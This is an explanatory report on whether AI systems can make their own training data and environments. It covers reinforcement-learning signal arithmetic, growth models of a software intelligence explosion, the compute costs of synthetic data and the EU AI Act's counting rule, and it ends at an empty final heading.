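# Can automated AI research remove the data and environment bottlenecks on AI progress?

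## What AI progress is made from, and what is in dispute

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the program. They show it examples or let it practise, and after each batch a procedure adjusts the weights so that the program does a little better. Training requires computing power (compute), algorithms that determine how the weights change, and material to learn from. That material used to be mostly text copied from the internet. It now also includes practice tasks, the simulated settings in which models attempt them, and ways to score the attempts.

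AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, such as writing code and running experiments, and many people in the field expect them to do much more. Researchers disagree about whether AI systems can also supply the examples and practice tasks that their successors will need, or whether these will keep depending on people and the world outside the lab.

### How a language model learns

The first stage of training is pretraining. The developer splits a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If the text runs "water boils at 100 degrees Celsius" and the model gave "Celsius" a low probability, training adjusts the weights to make that word more likely next time. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence,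 states that the largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen material. Some of this text was synthetic data, meaning training data written by a model. The team's pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of it for the family's pretraining.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but cannot reliably carry out a job. Developers therefore add supervised training on demonstrations, in which the model learns to predict, again token by token, what a competent worker did. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a collection of about 370,000 conversations in which an agent receives a job, types commands into a live computer terminal, reads the output and tries again. The agent was another language model, so these examples were also machine-written. A model trained by imitation copies the faults in its demonstrations along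 with the skill. From its bug-fixing demonstrations, Nvidia removed attempts in which the agent kept looping between editing and testing, and attempts in which it spent most of its turns reading code and hardly ever changed it.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by practice instead of from worked examples. It attempts a task and receives a score, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Because the model is not copying demonstrations, it can find methods that no demonstration contained. Someone still has to supply the tasks and a reliable way to score the attempts.

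In this report, an environment is the simulated setting in which a model acts, such as a code repository or a working copy of a spreadsheet program. A task is one goal inside an environment, with a way of scoring attempts at it. The verifier, or grader, is the program or model that scores the attempts. A trajectory is the step-by-step record of one attempt, including what the model wrote, which commands it ran, and the results. Industry usage is looser. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at the startups that sell them training material, and found that some use "environment" for a single software container with one task in it.

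Coding tasks are the standard case, and many resemble those in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose contents the research institute Epoch AI has described. The model receives a bug report and the software project's code from before a human programmer fixed the bug. The verifier has some tests that fail because of the bug and should pass after a correct fix, and others that already pass and should keep passing. Suppose a calendar program miscounts the days in February of a leap year. The model finds the function that computes month lengths, changes a line, perhaps runs the program to check the output, and submits. The verifier applies the change and runs both sets of tests. The attempt scores 1 if the leap-year tests now pass and the others still pass, and 0 otherwise. Training then reinforces whatever scored well, whether or not the test writer intended it.

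A lone score says little, so common methods compare several attempts at the same task. The K2-Horizon team had its largest model make between 8 and 128 attempts per task, depending on the kind of work, and used a variant of a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

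If two of eight attempts at the leap-year bug succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The two successes get an advantage of about +1.7 and the six failures about −0.6. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones.

If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the scores don't change the weights. The same happens when all eight succeed. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G attempts yields no signal as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that the model solves the task. With eight attempts, this is less than 1 percent for a task that the model solves half the time, but 85 percent for one that it solves one time in fifty. Making 128 attempts at the harder task lowers the probability to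 about 8 percent but takes sixteen times the compute. More attempts don't help with tasks that the model always or never solves.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment on this extreme case, using 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. When the researchers trained on only those problems, the scores provided no signal, and the weights changed mainly because of a side term in the method that keeps the model close to its starting point. This result applies to learning by comparison, but perhaps not to learning in general. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes newer methods that extract some signal from such groups, for instance by using the model's uncertainty at each token, but it treats the general problem as open. A single successful trajectory can still serve as a demonstration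 for supervised training.

A task stops being useful once a model gets too good at it. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, and one suggested discarding a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent. As models improve, people or automated systems have to keep making harder tasks.

### One input or several

Forecasters have often treated compute as the main thing that makes AI systems more capable, and measured everything else against it. Anson Ho, in an explainer for Epoch AI, defines software progress as improvements in algorithms or data that reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from these improvements. If a new training method achieves with one unit of compute what used to take three, a lab with ten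 units can do what once took thirty, so its effective compute is thirty.

The single-input picture is the view that effective compute alone is enough to predict what AI systems will be able to do, because all the other inputs follow from it. On this view, a lab with plenty of effective compute can scrape, buy or generate whatever data it needs, so forecasts don't need to include data separately.

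That is a simplification, as Ho acknowledges. The efficiency gain is not a fixed multiplier. In a comparison that Ho discusses, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beat an older design by a factor of about 6 at one scale of training and by a factor of 26 at thirty times that scale. The definition is a bigger problem for the question of data, because it counts improvements in data as efficiency gains. A period in which labs paid people for better and better data therefore looks the same in the effective-compute figures as a period in which somebody invented better algorithms. If the supply of such data later ran short, nobody could have foreseen it from those figures.

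Some developers now credit data and environments with most of the recent gains. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes no new algorithm for the stages after pretraining, and attributes essentially all the improvement there to the scale, variety and checkability of synthetic data and environments. This is DeepSeek's own interpretation, and the paper also shows scores rising as DeepSeek put more compute into reinforcement learning, so both the tasks and the compute contributed to the gains.

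It is unclear which side this supports. DeepSeek automated its pipelines, using AI agents to set up the coding environments, attempt the tasks and check them for faults. The pipelines turned compute into training material, which fits the single-input picture. But they also used public code written by people, and records of working sessions provided by employees and outside partners.

At issue is whether training data is endogenous. An input is endogenous when the process that uses it also produces it. A farmer who saves part of each harvest as seed has an endogenous supply of seed, and a bigger harvest allows a bigger sowing. Rain is not endogenous, because a bigger harvest doesn't bring more of it. Training data would be endogenous if AI progress itself generated the data that further progress requires. Like the farmer, who can't sell the grain kept for seed, a lab would still face a tradeoff,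 because compute used to generate data can't be used to run experiments.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean different things, and fixing one shortage may not help with another. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage, a division he credits to Herbie Bradley. A lab short of quantity needs more of the kinds of data it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding environments of the same difficulty. A lab short of quality needs data that shows the same skills done better, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematics problems instead of mediocre ones. A lab short of coverage needs data on skills that its existing data does not represent at all, such as operating machines in a factory.

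Suppose a lab wants its AI to build financial models in a spreadsheet. If it has a thousand recordings of analysts at work but needs a hundred thousand like them, the problem is quantity. If it has plenty of recordings, but students made them all and it needs to see how a senior banker does the job, the problem is quality. If it has a million finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built one, the problem is coverage. It is not obvious that the AI could learn what to do first from more spreadsheets or more polished ones.

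### Why a second input matters to an intelligence explosion

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 that the first machine cleverer than people would set one off. In a software intelligence explosion, this happens with hardly any growth in hardware. AI systems do the research that improves AI software, and the better software makes them more capable or lets more copies of them run on the same chips. The larger research force then improves the software faster still. Whether this loop speeds up or peters out depends on the returns to software research, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the loop speeds up.

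This account treats research effort as the only scarce input, and AI makes it abundant. A second scarce input would limit the speedup. If a research programme spends four fifths of its time on coding and experiments and one fifth waiting for people to record demonstrations, infinitely fast AI programmers would make it only five times as fast. Toner and colleagues call this the Amdahl's law model, after a rule in computer science about how much a system speeds up when only one part of it gets faster. If AI systems can produce the demonstrations too, the limit goes away. If they can do so only at great expense, or if the results are inferior, the demonstrations will still slow progress by an uncertain amount.

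### Three questions

Data limits may delay the automation of AI research. Code is abundant, but much less material shows how a good researcher decides which experiment to run. If practice on one kind of research task carries over poorly to others, labs may have to create separate data for most parts of the job.

Data limits might slow the explosion in AI progress that could follow the automation of AI research. By then AI systems would be inventing techniques that no person had written about, so somebody would have to produce training material on them. The lab would at least have its own research to study and practise on.

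A lack of data might slow the spread of AI skill from research to other work. A system that does excellent AI research may lack the real-world data specific to a job such as running a hospital ward, which Toner and colleagues call "last-mile" data. How much of it the system would need depends on its sample efficiency, meaning how little data it needs to learn a skill. Some participants at the workshop behind *When AI Builds AI* found it self-evident that a system able to automate AI research would be good at many other things, while others expected each new field to require a major data-gathering effort.

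The answer to one of these questions does not determine the others. Research might take a long time to automate and then accelerate quickly, and explosive AI progress inside a lab might not affect most occupations for years.

On the view that effective compute is the single input to AI progress, data limits matter little at any of these points, because enough effective compute also provides the data. Davidson argues in the Forethought essay that data limits might significantly delay the automation of AI research and would slow an explosion, but would not stop it from accelerating or keep AI from learning most other work soon afterwards. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most skills outside coding, the necessary data is created only as people use AI systems in the world, so automating research inside a lab would not quickly produce mastery of much else.

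## Growth models in which AI makes its own training data

A formula with two inputs is enough to show when a shortage of data holds AI progress back and when it doesn't. Let K be the compute a lab uses for training, D the data it trains on, and Y the output, which can stand for how capable the resulting model is. Suppose that

Y = 2KD / (K + D)

This formula has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which measures how well more of one input makes up for a lack of the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At very high values, either can replace the other. At 0.5, compute is a poor replacement for data. If D stays at 1, no amount of compute can raise Y above 2.

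### When compute can produce data

Now let the lab make some of its own data. It has total compute K' and spends a share s of it on writing tasks, solutions and verifiers, which leaves K = (1 − s)K' for training. People supply a further amount of data, H. The lab's data is then

D = H + φ·s·K'

where φ (phi) is the productivity of data-making, meaning how much useful data a unit of compute yields. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates.

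Suppose H = 1 and K' = 10. A lab that makes no data gets Y = 1.82. If φ is 0.1, the lab does best by moving about 52 percent of its compute from training to making data, which raises Y by 27 percent, to about 2.31. If φ is 1, the best share is 45 percent and Y is 5.5, three times what the lab would get without synthetic data. If φ is 0.01 or lower, a lab of this size should make no data, because its compute raises Y more when used for training.

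Once data-making is worthwhile, the best split of compute gives

Y = 2(φK' + H) / (1 + √φ)²

Human data, H, enters this model only as a fixed addition, so it matters less as compute grows. If φ holds steady, Y then becomes proportional to compute, as in a model where compute is the only input, but with effective compute reduced by a constant factor. At φ = 1, a large lab gets as much output as a lab with a quarter of its compute and unlimited free data. At φ = 0.1, the reduction is about seventeenfold. A forecaster could measure this factor once, adjust for it, and predict progress from compute alone.

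This no longer works if φ falls as the lab grows. The last column below shows output when φ starts at 1 and drops tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Total compute | Human data only | φ stays at 0.1 | φ stays at 1 | φ falls as compute grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.31 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 12.7 | 50.5 | 12.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 116.6 | 500.5 | 18.2 |

In that last column, output levels off at 22 however much compute the lab adds. If φ fell less steeply, output would keep rising, but more slowly than compute.

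Better models need harder tasks, which take more compute to write, solve and check, and this lowers φ. But these models are also better at writing and checking tasks, which raises φ. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

It also adds human and machine-made data together as if they were interchangeable. That is reasonable when a lab needs more of the kinds of data it already has, but doubtful when it needs data on a skill that its existing data doesn't cover. The lab's models may be unable to demonstrate that skill, in which case φ might be close to zero for it. The value of φ also depends on H. For example, DeepSeek's automated pipelines started from code that people had written.

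The cap of 2 on output from human data alone assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.83 and equal weights on the two inputs, the cap would be 32, and a shortage of data would take much longer to constrain output. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a similar figure for compute and researchers: at that elasticity, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30 times, because compute would limit them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well compute and researchers substitute for each other, using figures for four leading labs from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the results inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Outsiders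 can't make even an inconclusive estimate for data, because hardly any estimates exist of what labs spend on it.

### Data in a feedback loop

The example describes one lab at one moment, while Cunningham and colleagues model how today's output affects tomorrow's inputs. They measure each link in a feedback loop as the percentage by which one quantity grows when another grows by 1 percent. Multiplying these numbers around a loop gives the loop's strength. If the loops' combined strength is above 1, progress accelerates even when no outside input is growing.

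One of their loops runs through data. More capable AI raises economic output, a larger economy generates more data, and the data makes AI more capable. Suppose the research loop, in which AI improves algorithms and better algorithms improve AI, has a strength of 0.8. On its own it would fizzle out. Now suppose that 1 percent more capability raises output by 0.5 percent, and that 1 percent more data raises capability by 0.5 percent. The data loop adds 0.25, and the total of 1.05 is enough for acceleration. (These numbers are again illustrative.)

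The model assumes that data accumulates in step with output, so it can't establish that data is endogenous. The feedback loop also runs through the economy, or through the revenue an AI company spends on data, so it is slower than research inside a data centre. Cunningham and colleagues leave the loop out of their main calculation partly for that reason.

In another version of the model, AI improves rapidly at research while a lack of data holds back its other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is the more likely kind in the near term.

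### Returns to software research

Most work on the software intelligence explosion sets data aside and concentrates on r, the returns to software research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, start from an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI systems do all the research, better software expands the research workforce, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is above 1.

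To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that software efficiency has just doubled, and the AI research workforce has doubled with it. If r is 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so the larger workforce needs exactly as long as before. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much research, and the workforce finishes in 71 percent of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much research and twice as long. (This assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done.)

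Chan and colleagues use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI. The central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90 percent intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2), and two of the three include values well below 1. Averaging across the subfields gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half. This calculation leaves out limits from compute or data.

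Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure with a simpler method. If progress has been steady, the return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1. The result is very sensitive to the growth rate of efficiency. Ho's best guess for Epoch AI is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which gives a return of 2.1. Ho's 80 percent range, from twofold to fiftyfold, gives returns from 0.6 to 3.6.

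Research effort in this calculation includes compute for experiments, which would hardly grow in a software intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues measure each input's contribution by its share of spending, and cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. Multiplying only the researchers would then have about a third of the effect of multiplying all inputs, so even a return of 2.1 would drop to 0.7. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a historical return above 1 doesn't guarantee an explosion on fixed hardware.

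Whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, would have to raise research effort by 15 percent for this to happen. A generous reading of engineers' self-reports implies an average increase of 9 percent per point since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues expect this figure to rise as AI takes over more of the work.

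If r is above 1, software quality in the equation becomes infinite on a definite date, which nobody expects to happen. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result depends on the exact form of the equation, and that slightly different forms produce growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord also discusses the generation time, which is the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. If it has a fixed minimum, growth can't become infinite in finite time, however large each improvement is. That minimum could include the time needed to make and check new training data, as well as the training run.

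### Gains that depend on scale

These estimates assume that past efficiency gains came from research. Some of the gains may instead have come from using old inventions in larger training runs. An innovation is scale-dependent if the efficiency it adds grows with training compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for such innovations by experiment. They first swapped out the components of a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the move to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 at small scale.

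They then trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, the result Ho cites. Extrapolating to a large 2023 training run, they estimate that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, accounts for a further factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with compute, and together they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. All other improvements contribute a factor of about 2.6.

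The estimate extrapolates from models with at most about 29 million adjustable weights, and the trend has to hold over roughly five further orders of magnitude in compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two innovations still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in trend is off by a quarter in either direction. But they ran no experiments on data, and their study covers only the period before the rise of reinforcement learning for language models. Unlike their study, an earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), found only negligible changes in how steeply performance improves with scale. It used published results for many different models, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of a single change than in a controlled experiment.

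Whether innovations are more useful at larger scales matters for an intelligence explosion because compute would be nearly constant during one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains that innovations equally useful at every scale produce the same capability gain at any fixed compute budget, while the gain from scale-dependent innovations can be much larger at bigger budgets. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or compute, whichever is smaller. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further has no effect unless the lab gets more compute.

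They also reply that researchers may have found scale-dependent algorithms because growing compute made those the ones worth looking for. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit a fixed compute budget. This is possible, but the historical record contains little evidence about how many such methods exist.

Davidson suggests in an essay for Forethought that algorithmic progress might have been half as fast if training compute had stayed constant. That would halve r, so a value of 1.4 would become 0.7. Davidson accepts that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues agree that growing compute has probably biased the estimates upward.

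Davidson nevertheless counts this as a limit on compute, not on data, because slow compute growth would cause the slowdown however much data the lab had. The label doesn't change the prediction of whether an explosion happens, since an r of 0.7 means the same thing either way, but it matters more for deciding what would help. If scale-dependence is the problem, a better supply of synthetic data won't remove it. Ho raises the opposite possibility, that recent gains came mostly from better data. In that case, the compute limit may be weaker than it looks, and better reinforcement learning environments might be enough to drive an explosion.

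Davidson's classification also fits less well when compute is growing. Under Chinchilla scaling, a training run with a hundred times the compute uses about ten times the data, so a lab with plenty of new chips and no new data couldn't get the full gain from a scale-dependent innovation. The classification fits an explosion on fixed hardware, but the historical gains depended on growth in both compute and data.

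### Separating algorithms from data spending

Herbie Bradley has proposed splitting measured software progress into two parts, one from better algorithms and one from growing spending on data. Forecasts usually combine the two. For example, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent AI progress to compute and half to software, counting data as part of software.

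The split between data and algorithms could change r, the return to research, considerably. Suppose efficiency and research effort both triple each year, and half of the efficiency gain (on a logarithmic scale) comes from larger data budgets. Better algorithms then raise efficiency by a factor of only about 1.7 a year, and r is 0.5 instead of 1. If Beren Millidge is right in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), data accounts for more than half of the gain.

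Whether 0.5 is the right value for an intelligence explosion depends on φ. If AI systems can make the kind of data that labs used to buy, data can keep contributing to progress. But the number of chips hardly grows in a software intelligence explosion, so a steady φ isn't enough. Software progress also has to raise the amount of useful data each chip can produce. Otherwise, the part of past progress that came from growing data budgets largely disappears from the forecast.

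It isn't always obvious whether an improvement counts as research or spending. A program that filters bad text out of a training set is research, and once it exists any lab can run it cheaply. Paying experts for new demonstrations every year is spending. An automated pipeline for making environments is both, because researchers design it once and it then uses compute every time it runs. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering gave a one-time boost, whereas AI could help design future environments.

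### Experiments that could measure these quantities

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs measure the trade-off between researchers and compute by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. This would be expensive, but varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

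Because of scale-dependence, experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues are needed with much larger training runs. Ho would like them to also cover data and the later stages of training. Few organisations could afford to test innovations at the scale of the largest models.

Researchers could study Bradley's split with a crossed experiment, training an old design and a new design on both old and new data, with the same compute for all four models. They would need to evaluate all four on the same tests, because a model's accuracy at predicting text depends on the text. Labs could also publish how much they spend on data each year. If they don't, Cunningham and colleagues suggest combining partial estimates from the companies that sell data.

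Neither Cunningham and colleagues nor Ho proposes a way to measure φ directly. One could run the same data-making pipeline with several compute budgets, train a copy of the same model on each resulting dataset, and compare how much the copies improve. Repeating this with stronger models and harder tasks would show whether φ rises or falls as AI advances.

*An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives a reason for pessimism about what such experiments can establish in the next year or two. Today's AI systems probably can't carry out the whole research process, so their contributions will run into diminishing returns whether or not a later system could set off an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by the evaluation group METR that fits this expectation. AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but mostly stopped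 making progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. The objection applies most strongly to experiments on AI researchers. Whether an algorithm's advantage grows with scale doesn't depend on who did the research, and neither does how much an old design gains from new data. A measurement of φ is an intermediate case, since it would describe the models that made the data and might not hold for their successors.

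## Counting synthetic data as a compute cost

Part of φ, the amount of useful data that a unit of compute yields, comes down to arithmetic. When a model writes the data, the lab pays for inference, which is the compute needed to run a trained model. It pays for the attempts it throws away as well as the ones it keeps:

compute for data = (tokens kept ÷ acceptance rate) × compute per token

The acceptance rate is the share of generated tokens that the lab keeps after checking. If every kept token is equally useful, φ is the acceptance rate divided by the compute used per generated token. A forecaster who accepts this can leave data out as a separate input, as the single-input picture does, because a lab that wants more data only has to run its models for longer.

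### A worked example

Suppose a lab wants a trillion tokens of worked solutions from a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. Producing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP (floating-point operations). If the lab keeps one token in ten, it has to generate ten trillion, which takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP. (I.e. the model size and acceptance rate are assumptions, chosen for round numbers.)

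Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because it also computes how to adjust the weights. Training a model of the same size on the trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and making the data takes a little over three times as much compute as training on it. At an acceptance rate of one third, the two would take equal compute. At 2 percent, about the lowest success rate that Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted from a task, making the data takes 10^25 FLOP, or 17 times as much as the training.

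The gap can be wider in dollars, because inference usually achieves a smaller share of a chip's peak speed than training does. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that pretraining achieves roughly 15 to 35 percent of peak speed, and that reinforcement learning achieves less because so much of it is inference. If training achieves 25 percent, generation achieves 10 percent, an Nvidia H800 chip costs two dollars an hour, and one token in ten is accepted, the data costs about $11 million and the training run about $1.3 million. A lab can reduce the difference by generating the data with a smaller model or by training several models on the same data.

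### How labs divide their research compute

The formula gives the compute needed to generate a dataset, but not how much data the labs generate. The closest public evidence comes from Epoch AI's estimates of how much research and development (R&D) compute goes into final training runs, which produce the models a company releases.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
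|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared that spending with the estimated training cost of the models each company released, shifted by one quarter because the spending comes before the release. They converted each model's training compute into dollars using assumptions about chip speed, utilization and rental prices, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for those assumptions to see how much the result varied.

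The uncertainty is large because a single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and the 90 percent interval for that model's cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with an interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Denain and Wu treat the 12.2 percent as a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

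For OpenAI, Epoch AI relied on press reports of documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute, and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024. For GPT-4.5, one of the main models of the period, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. Multiplying all the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying all the high ones gives $1.2 billion, although neither extreme is likely.

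Even precise figures wouldn't show how much labs spend on synthetic data, because the 77 to 90 percent spent outside final training runs combines data generation with experiments at various scales, basic research, and unreleased models. The final-run share also includes some model-generated text, since Denain and Wu count reinforcement learning there, including the model's own practice attempts. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's 2025 spending has the same limitation because it lists $4.1 billion for R&D compute as a single item.

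### Where the 20 percent figure comes from

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, cites "some guesses" that data generation takes around 20 percent of compute, and infers that each company spends billions on it. The most likely source of that figure is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion. Dean estimates that synthetic data took 20 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2024, and projects that this share will hold through 2026 and reach 27 percent in early 2027.

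Dean calls this part of the forecast "a best guess not an informed forecast". In its illustration of what 20 percent could have produced, a large unreleased model writes 5 trillion tokens, all of which OpenAI keeps, and GPT-4o writes 500 trillion, of which OpenAI keeps about one in sixteen. The total kept is roughly 35 trillion tokens. The illustration shows that the guess is physically plausible, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did this.

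The guess is also part of a compute budget that is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. Dean assigns 40 percent of OpenAI's 2024 compute to training runs and only 4 percent to research experiments. Epoch AI's figures put final training runs at about 7 percent of all compute, including the compute that served customers. Dean's category may include runs that never led to a release, so the two numbers don't strictly contradict each other. But if much of what Dean counts as training was experiments or data generation, the 20 percent figure could be too high or too low.

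The 20 percent in Dean's budget is a share of all compute, which makes it about 31 percent of the compute for training and research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion. Data generation would then cost OpenAI $10 billion at Dean's share, $2.5 billion at 5 percent, and $20 billion at 40 percent. No public evidence rules out any of these shares.

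### Data in published takeoff models

Forecasts of how fast AI will progress once it automates research mostly follow the single-input picture, though they get there in different ways.

Davidson's 2023 model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, sets a level of effective compute at which AI can do all the tasks in AI research. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), research effort in Davidson's model increases effective compute by raising software efficiency, and data is not modeled separately.

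Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025), similarly uses effective compute as a sufficient statistic for AI capabilities, meaning that once you know it, no other input improves the prediction. The model includes synthetic data generation among the phases of training, so it can count the compute this requires, but it can't represent data being scarce or bad. Erdil and colleagues warn that this omission could make their automation timelines too optimistic, especially for tasks that need physical experiments, and they suggest adding data as an input that complements compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* gives a reason to think the omission is tolerable. The report projects that finding data for training runs a thousand times larger than today's may be challenging, but that synthetic data, together with images, video and other non-text data,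 should be enough.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, counts data as part of software progress. The December 2025 version of its model implicitly assumes that progress in data is proportional to progress in algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, moved the model's median timeline from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors and for data bottlenecks that the model leaves out. Lifland guesses that including data in the model would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where labs can't fully rely on synthetic data.

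The project then shortened its forecasts. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the AI Futures Project's next update shortened timelines slightly again. An automated coder here means an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. Coding is the area where tests make checking easy, so a shorter forecast for coding doesn't show whether data is scarce elsewhere.

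Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, likewise counts data as part of software. Cunningham and colleagues do give data its own feedback loop but leave that loop out of their main calculation.

Treating data as part of software assumes that φ rises as fast as algorithms improve, because the number of chips hardly grows in a software intelligence explosion. A lab that already uses 20 percent of its compute for data could increase that amount at most fivefold, which would leave no compute for anything else. Any further gain has to come from generating tokens with less compute, higher acceptance rates, or data from which models learn more per token.

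### The European Union's counting rule

European regulators have adopted part of the same accounting. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and it imposes extra safety duties on the model's provider. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), that total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including any data the provider discarded. In the Commission's example, a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10.

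This is the formula from the start of the section, with the acceptance rate included. In the worked example, data generation becomes the larger part of the total. At an acceptance rate of 2 percent, generating the trillion tokens would by itself bring the model to the threshold, even though training on them takes only 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The guidelines, which aren't legally binding but set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, also leave several things out. Providers need not count:

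- the compute behind synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data
- failed experiments in data generation whose results the provider discards
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning

Some of these exemptions have odd results. If the lab in the example published its trillion tokens, the 10^25 FLOP used to generate them would no longer count, even though the model trained on them would be the same. A lab that hired people to write equally good solutions would also count no compute for the writing. The rule uses the amount of compute that went into a model as a proxy for what the model can do. It also depends on providers being able to trace which generated data ended up in which model,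 which is difficult when a lab mixes parts of many datasets. The Commission allows a 30 percent margin of error in the estimates.

### Costs outside the formula

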